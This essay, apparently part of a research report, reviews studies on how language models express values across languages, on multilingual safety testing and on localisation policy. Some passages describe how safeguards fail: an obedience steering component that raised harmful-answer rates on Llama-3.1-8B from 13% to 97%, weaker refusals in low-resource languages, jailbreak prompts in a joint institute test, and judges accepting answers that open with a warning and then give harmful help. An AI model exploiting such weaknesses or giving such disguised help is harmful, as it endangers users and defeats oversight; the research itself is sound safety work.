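The gap between languages is probably real for these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, but its size is uncertain. Google Translate produced the scenarios in the other seven languages, and the researchers translated the answers back into English before GPT-4.1 rated them. That translation could turn a reluctant concession in Hindi into plain approval. In a check by two people, the ratings matched exactly only 56% of the time, though 95% were within a point.

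### Judging the values in other people's writing

A chatbot can express values in its own answers but be poor at recognising them in someone else's. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten leading models recognise values. Native speakers of 14 languages judged whether the values conveyed in 4,750 answers to questions about public issues were appropriate, and the study compared the models' verdicts with theirs.

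Given only a definition of appropriateness, the models were right 69–76% of the time. The gap between a model's best and worst language ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, with 83% accuracy in Spanish and 57% in Chinese.

When GPT-5.2 used a detailed checklist instead, Chinese became its best language, at 79%, and Spanish fell to 68%. The checklist made the model much stricter, so it caught 95% of the inappropriate answers but also rejected 63% of the acceptable ones. The gap between the languages reversed when the instructions changed, so it can't be a fixed fact about how well the model understands values in Chinese.

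The questions came from websites in each language, so the Spanish and Chinese sets also differ in content. This makes the test more realistic than one built on translations, but the languages harder to compare.

### What a value direction is

The tests so far use only the model's outputs, but researchers can also examine how it processes text internally. A model represents each word as a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B) and updates the list in a series of steps called layers.

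A tiny hypothetical model has only two numbers, which average (5, 2) when it writes answers telling the woman in Durban to keep her promise and (1, 5) when it writes answers telling her to break it. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (4, −3), which points from promise-breaking towards promise-keeping. Scaling this to a length of 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), the model's value direction for keeping promises.

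Researchers can then add the direction to the model's numbers while it writes. If the numbers for an undecided answer are (3, 4), adding twice the direction gives (4.6, 2.8), much closer to the average for keeping the promise. If the model now recommends keeping the house more often, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

In practice, researchers average over thousands of answers on many subjects so the direction doesn't just represent houses or grandmothers. They also pick the layers where the two groups of answers are furthest apart, or where adding the direction has the most effect.

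### Whether a direction works in another language

Xu and colleagues computed directions from their Chinese dilemmas and added them while models answered in the other five languages. The models agreed more with the corresponding values in all five, which the researchers describe as evidence of "partial" sharing between languages.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, worked from English instead, using Schwartz's ten values. They took the directions from the model's ordinary answers to real users' questions. They then tested these directions on Schwartz's six-point questionnaire and on written answers that another model scored from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gains for Qwen2.5-7B.

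| | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Written answers | +1.03 | +0.85 | +1.01 | +1.06 | +0.93 |

On the questionnaire, the English directions worked better in Spanish and French than in English. In written answers, they worked about equally well in all five languages.

Han and colleagues also computed directions from answers the model gave when told to prioritise a particular value. The parts these directions shared with the first set formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with benevolence near universalism.

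These models seem to use some of the same internal representations for values in every language tested. If a model learned each language's values separately, a direction derived from Chinese text should have little or no effect in Russian.

But a direction can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to the value. Han and colleagues found that the directions from instructed answers contain a component that seems to represent obedience in general. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 97% of the time after this component was added, up from 13%. Someone who used such a direction to make a model more "traditional" in Korean might partly be making it more obedient.

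A direction that works in two languages also doesn't show that their speakers share a concept. A direction for English "hand" would probably work in most Russian sentences that contain *ruka*, but the experiment wouldn't show that *ruka* also covers the arm. Translated test materials make such differences even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues tested Chinese directions on translations of Chinese dilemmas, so anything distinctive about the Chinese idea of integrity was carried over in the translation. Schwartz's questionnaire has a similar problem because it lists the same values in every language.

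In the survey of Chinese values described earlier, respondents grouped dependability with success and social order more than with caring for others. Researchers could miss that difference even if an English direction for benevolence worked well in Chinese. To find it, they would need to derive a separate direction for each language from text its speakers had written for themselves, then look for cases where the two directions lead to different answers.

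### Models that hardly change

Other researchers have found very little variation between languages in some models. Switzerland is unusually well suited to testing this because its government explains each national referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so researchers don't have to translate anything. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official texts for 48 referendums and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, and Mistral's model on only 50%.

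Memorization might account for some of this consistency. GPT-5.4's votes in German also matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums. A model that has memorized the results could vote the same way in every language without relying on any values.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, such as one proposing a ban on unpaid internships. They scored the answers on six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, including how readily people accept unequal power. For most models and dimensions, switching between English and Chinese made no statistically significant difference. They concluded that a model reflects the country where it was developed more than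 the language of the question.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The main comparison between American and Chinese models used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored much like the American ones on unequal power. The finding about language also has problems, because one dimension rests on just 24 statements, too few to detect a modest change, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

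*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on ten personal dilemmas with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. When the dilemmas were in the local language instead of English, Claude's advice favoured the group more, Gemini's favoured the individual more, and GPT-5.4's didn't change. These differences suggest that using a language isn't enough to make a model express the values of its speakers.

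When a model expresses the same values in different languages, one reason may be that it often reasons in English. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models rated the political histories of several countries and frequently wrote out their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. A model could reason about a Zulu question much as it would about an English one, and use Zulu only for the final answer.

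The conflicting findings are easier to reconcile if a model's verdicts are treated separately from its manner. The Swiss test records only yes or no, whereas Anthropic's axes mostly concern tone, detail and willingness to criticise. Claude could vote the same way in French and German and still be gentler about a business plan in Hindi. Some of the largest changes in verdict came from small or old models, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.2's results in Spanish and Chinese are a reason not to assume that newer models are consistent.

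### Too much variation or too little

Few people would object if Claude uses the honorific *ji* in Hindi. But whether a business plan will lose money doesn't depend on the language of the question. A Hindi speaker who gets encouragement where a Russian speaker gets a warning about the same plan is worse off, however pleasant the conversation. Anyone who thinks human rights are universal should be troubled if a model accepts a travel ban more readily in Chinese than in Spanish.

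The complaint that models' values vary too little is strongest where customs and circumstances differ. The three models in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* were more individualist than the people surveyed, by an average of 0.76 on the study's scale and by 1.85 in Nigeria. A Nigerian who asks whether to move abroad against her parents' wishes may get advice that most of her neighbours would find odd. She may want that advice, and it can be good without matching her country's average opinion.

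A user's language is a poor guide to their values. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and many Nigerians write to chatbots in English. The same study found that the models' advice for Japan was instead *less* individualist than Japanese people's own survey answers, apparently because the models relied on old stereotypes. All three models responded strongly when the prompt named the user's country, so they can adapt when given better information than the language of the question.

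The variation that does exist also corresponds poorly to differences between people. Farid and colleagues compared models' decisions in six languages with the moral values reported by annotators in each language. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values reliably predicted the models' decisions. Caring for others wasn't a reliable predictor in any of the six languages.

So both complaints seem justified, each about a different part of an answer. The woman in Durban would presumably welcome a more courteous reply in Zulu. But if that reply also left out the second valuation, she would miss useful advice, and she wouldn't know unless she asked again in English.

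## Training and testing models in many languages

The woman in Durban shouldn't have to repeat her question in English to get the whole answer. To make that unnecessary, developers work mainly on post-training, often starting from written principles.

### One principle on its way through post-training

Suppose a team in California writes the principle "respect the user's autonomy", meaning that the model should give people the relevant facts and let them decide. Even in English, someone could read it as an instruction to do whatever the user asks.

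A translator who puts the principle into Chinese will probably choose *zizhu* (自主), which Chinese speakers also use for autonomous weapons. Another option is *zizhi* (自治), the word for self-governing regions such as Tibet. The team could instead leave the principle in English and rely on the model to apply it in every language. That avoids a bad translation, but it also means nobody has to work out what the principle means in other languages, such as Zulu.

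Training also requires examples. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. If these answers are all about Americans deciding whether to leave a job, the model may learn that an autonomous person decides alone.

A rater then has to choose between answers. One Zulu answer might tell the woman that the house is hers to sell, and another might add that she could call a family meeting first. A rater in California could see the meeting as pressure, while a rater in Durban could see it as how a responsible adult makes such a decision, yet both would say they were rewarding respect for her autonomy.

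Developers often use a model judge, a second language model that scores the answers, instead of human raters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Indian languages that compared GPT-4 with human raters. After allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.49 out of 1 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored one answer at a time. Agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. The paper also covers some studies that never compared their judge with people. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) used both GPT-4o and three native speakers of each language to rate outputs.

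Training changes how likely a model is to give each answer, but perhaps not equally in every language. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three small models preferred safe answers to unsafe ones, using 100 English examples and machine translations of them. The preference was much weaker in languages with less training data. If a model gives the approved answer twenty times the probability of the alternative in English but only twice in Zulu, a small change in the question could make the alternative more likely in Zulu.

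### Weaker safeguards outside English

Researchers call languages with little digital text and few training materials "low-resource". *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a persistent gap in safety between these languages and English. One of the studies, from 2024, found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

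This can also harm people with no bad intentions. The review cites a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, described toxic local products as safe for people when answering questions in Hausa. A test translated from English would probably not mention those products. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found a related weakness in ChatGPT, which did worst on questions where the wording isn't violent and noticing the physical danger takes common sense.

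The same study found that safety training in English carried over only partly to other languages. Translating the training data doesn't necessarily fix this. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that training a model on translated examples of which answers people prefer made harmful answers rarer in high-resource languages but helped little or not at all in low-resource ones. Lemofouet and colleagues link such failures partly to the shortage of text in those languages during the first stage of training.

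Many safety tests only count refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that these tests miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. It also notes that poor grammar can confuse the results, since an incoherent answer in a low-resource language is not a refusal but would give a criminal little help.

Researchers have also studied some languages much more than others. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap was growing and that even widely used languages other than English got very little attention. They also found that researchers rarely study a non-English language on its own. Tests can also differ from ordinary use because many people mix Hindi or Arabic with English in one message, as *Bridging the Multilingual Safety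 Divide* (2026) observes.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) still found a large gap for many languages outside a small dominant group. Much of this evidence comes from old models, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is now.

### A joint test in ten languages

Several governments have tried to measure the gap together. Singapore led a test for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* that English-centred training and testing might leave gaps elsewhere. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the British institute did. Its new name, the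 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, appears in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which the institutes began with 699 English prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means trying to get a model to abandon its rules. They translated the prompts, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human annotators then judged the answers too, and their verdicts took precedence.

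On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language came within roughly 10–15% of those in English. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, answers in English were about 8% worse than those in the best other language for one model and 14% worse for the other.

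The model judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. So a judge can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of training data. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. For example, someone asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample needed and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer, but the annotator thought it encouraged the test.

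The Farsi answers show how hard it can be to separate tone from substance. When a user wrote about denying girls an education, the English answer strongly condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said that girls could benefit from education and only subtly disagreed. Both were acceptable under the rules. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer said to avoid him and tell the authorities, while the Farsi answer recommended talking to him. This advice differed in substance, not just tone, but the judge missed the difference. In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't.

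Translation sometimes changed what a prompt tested. The Canadian team that judged the Cantonese answers pointed out that one supposedly illegal request, involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was legal in Canada because Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese, and one replied entirely in English to half the prompts.

Vij and colleagues call the results indicative. The results come from one run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The Farsi findings come from one person, who notes that the prompts were in formal Farsi, while people might chat with a model informally.

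*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) objects to how the countries divided the work. Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models or define the measures. The paper calls this "extractive collaboration". That seems a little harsh, since the participating institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Kenya had no documented right to repeat the test or change it. Careful annotation can't add harms that the test leaves out, even if a Kenyan annotator thinks they are the ones that matter most in Kiswahili.

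The network's next exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes again started from English tasks and translated them into eight languages. This time they used two models as judges, and translated the instructions to see whether that changed the judges' reasoning.

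### An instruction that seemed to backfire

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that a safety instruction made matters worse in some languages, rather than just being less effective. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, calls this "alignment backfire".

In each simulation, a language model played ten people living in a residential facility, where an authority figure imposed increasing sexual coercion over 15 turns. None, some or all of the ten received an extra instruction to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. The instruction leaves the model unchanged, unlike post-training. It was in English whatever language the group spoke.

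Fukui scored each group by counting words and punctuation:

pathology = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Each term is standardised, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above the average. Private thoughts are remarks in brackets or between asterisks, which Fukui takes as a sign of withdrawal.

With Llama 3.3 70B, giving everyone the instruction lowered the pathology score in English and raised it in Japanese. In a second study of 16 languages, the score fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, with the largest rises in Dutch, Italian and French. Fukui grouped the languages by whether the score rose or fell in a first round of simulations, so the two groups had to differ in that round. Over the whole range of doses, the eight languages where the score had risen showed no reliable effect on average, so for most of them it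 is safer to say that the instruction didn't work than that it backfired.

The difference between the two groups of languages came only from private thoughts. Changes in sexual content and protective speech didn't reliably differ between the two language groups. Whether the instruction did harm therefore depends on whether a character's bracketed thoughts show withdrawal from the group or second thoughts about what the group is doing.

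Fukui also reports that the instruction increased "dissociation", a gap between what the characters say and what they do, in 15 of the 16 languages. The formula makes this less surprising:

dissociation = private thoughts + protective speech − sexual content

Suppose the instruction works perfectly, raising protective speech by one unit, lowering sexual content by one unit and leaving private thoughts unchanged. Pathology falls by two, as it should, but dissociation rises by two. A successful instruction would therefore look like a psychological problem on the dissociation measure.

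The last study tested two other models. The table gives effects on the pathology score in standard deviations, and negative values mean that the instruction lowered the score. The last two columns show how many times more protective speech the groups produced with the instruction than without it.

| | Effect, English | Effect, Japanese | Protective speech, English | Protective speech, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
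| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 | 2.41 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 | 1.17 | 0.99 |

Only Llama got worse in Japanese. Fukui had also set a manipulation check to test whether the instruction worked as intended, which required protective speech to rise by a factor of more than 1.2. Both new models failed it in both languages. Fukui treats this as a finding about how models differ, but concedes that the instruction may not have influenced them. In that case, the last study provides little evidence about whether the Japanese result generalises.

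The materials for the 16-language study add further doubt, because a language model translated them and no native speaker reviewed them. Only the English groups received their instruction in the language they were speaking. An obvious next step would be to run the Japanese groups with a Japanese instruction. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence that safety instructions do harm in half of the languages, though it is still a good reason to test them in each one.

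### Claude's answers and those of 90 countries

Even if a principle works equally well in every language, people may object to whose principle it is. Claude's constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers with World Values Survey results from 90 countries. Pourdavood chose 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly, about subjects such as homosexuality, religion and military rule, and asked Claude each one five times in English.

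Claude's answers correlated most closely with the average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya had the lowest correlation, at 0.28.

A correlation of 0.86 means that Claude tended to score high on the questions where the German average is high. It doesn't mean that Claude answers like a typical German, because two sets of answers can rise and fall together while one is much more extreme. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer was outside the range of national averages.

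Pourdavood's description of these as positions that no human population holds is true of national averages but misleading about people. Claude answered 10 when asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A country can average 10 only if every respondent says 10. Many people in the most tolerant country presumably did say 10, which puts each of them above every national average too.

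Claude's answers are closer to some countries' average answers than to others' on questions chosen because they divide countries. This doesn't show that Claude's advice would suit a particular German or be wrong for a particular Libyan. Orlowski and colleagues go further and argue that a model can't be culturally aligned in general, only in a particular exchange with a particular user.

The study also does not show that the constitution caused the pattern. A smaller Claude model gave nearly the same answers, but it came from the same company and may have had similar training data. Pourdavood acknowledges that the data could be responsible. To separate the effect of the constitution from that of the data, researchers would need to test a version of Claude trained without the constitution.

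Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In three-quarters of the comparisons, the position behind Claude's advice didn't change. When it did, it moved towards the country's average 60% of the time. Pourdavood concludes that Claude adapts its rhetoric but not its values, though its mix of rhetorical strategies was also much the same for every country. Claude explicitly left the matter to the user's values or culture in 3.5% of its answers, which somebody who cares about autonomy might find low.

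In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, by contrast, naming the user's country strongly affected three models, including a Claude model. The choice of questions may explain the difference. A model could easily adjust its advice about moving away from one's parents without adjusting its view of military coups.

### Four ways to train

A developer can use one set of principles and examples, mostly in English, for every language. This is cheap and in principle treats everyone alike, but it works only as well as the model transfers what it has learned to other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 method that helps with this transfer by training a model to represent the same content similarly in different languages, without needing example answers in each one.

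Translating the training data gives the model practice in the language. The quality of the translations matters more than the quantity. In a Hindi study from the same review, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. But the makers of LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, found that naively translated data made their filter worse. Singaporeans mix languages and insult one another in ways not found in American datasets.

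Data from native speakers should fix this, although it is expensive. As a compromise, CultureGuard uses language models to generate examples adapted to each culture and native speakers to check them. A filter trained on 386,000 such examples in nine languages beat filters trained on translated English data on tests in languages other than English. Filters only sort text into safe and unsafe. Writing good advice about a family quarrel is harder, and native speakers are more likely to disagree about which advice is good.

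The remaining option is localisation, which means adapting a model to the language, laws and customs of a place. A local version can cover harms that outsiders would overlook, as LionGuard 2 does for Singapore. It can also give a government a chance to ask for changes that have little to do with safety.

### What may vary

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The rule about facts covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it might not apply to a government's own app built on the same model. Other limits, including a ban on enabling persecution or mass surveillance, apply to every use of the company's models.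 OpenAI is testing a local version of ChatGPT with students in Estonia.

The Farsi answer about girls' education is a hard case for this rule. A firm condemnation and a mild remark that girls could benefit from school can contain the same facts, so the difference might seem to be only one of tone. But a father deciding whether to keep his daughter home from school could take the mild answer as permission.

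After finding that Claude's expressed values differ between languages, Anthropic said it wasn't sure how much of this variation was desirable. The constitution names values such as warmth and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic thinks deciding this would require understanding and weighing the views of the people who speak each language. This is a reasonable position for a researcher, but a developer can't use it to decide whether the next difference is a fault to fix.

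### A father in Kampala

Suppose a father in Kampala writes to a model in Luganda. His 19-year-old son has just told him that he is gay. The father's parents want him to say this is wrong, his wife wants to support their son, and he doesn't know what to do. Pourdavood gave Claude almost the same problem in English.

Since 2023, Ugandan law has punished same-sex acts with life imprisonment and the "promotion" of homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison. In a 2013 Pew survey, 96% of Ugandans said that society should not accept homosexuality. The law and this majority view conflict with the principle that nobody should suffer for being gay. The principle "respect the user's autonomy" helps little here, because the user is the father and the son has more to lose.

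A model with one rule for all languages would probably tell the father to support his son. In Pourdavood's tests, Claude usually presented several views on moral questions and leaned towards the permissive one, and naming Nigeria or Egypt made little difference. The principle would stay the same across languages, but the practical advice might not be safe. Joining a local support group or being open with the neighbours is good advice in Stockholm, but could get the son arrested in Kampala.

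Translated training data would improve the model's Luganda but would not correct this mistake. If the translator used an insulting word for "gay", the model might repeat it to the father.

Native speakers would know who might report the son and how to disagree with a grandparent respectfully. But if the developer recruits raters at random, most of them may well prefer an answer that condemns the son. Gay Ugandans and their parents are native speakers too, so the ratings depend heavily on which native speakers the developer recruits.

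A local version that followed Ugandan law strictly might not encourage the father to accept his son, in case that counted as promoting homosexuality. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT would have to tell him that it had left something out because of the law. It could address him more formally than it would a Swede. It couldn't tell him that homosexuality is a disease, a classification the World Health Organization dropped in 1990. The ban on enabling persecution should also stop it from helping him report his son. But "support him" is advice, not a fact, so the rule about facts doesn't settle whether the model should say it. That rule also has to allow facts to be more relevant in some places than in others, since a father in Stockholm doesn't need to hear about Ugandan prison sentences.

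Anthropic's approach would begin by asking Luganda speakers what they want. The grandparents, the mother and the son would give different answers, and a majority vote would go against the son. The constitution doesn't mention languages, so whoever trains the model would still have to decide how much his view should count.

The most defensible approach is probably to keep the medical facts and the son's protection the same in every language, and to have Luganda speakers, including gay ones, write the rest. As with the treaty on AI incidents, the shared part should describe actions, such as "don't help anyone report him, throw him out or try to cure him". Human raters would need to read each answer to the end, because a model judge could easily approve one that opens with a warning about the law but closes by suggesting a talk with the local police.
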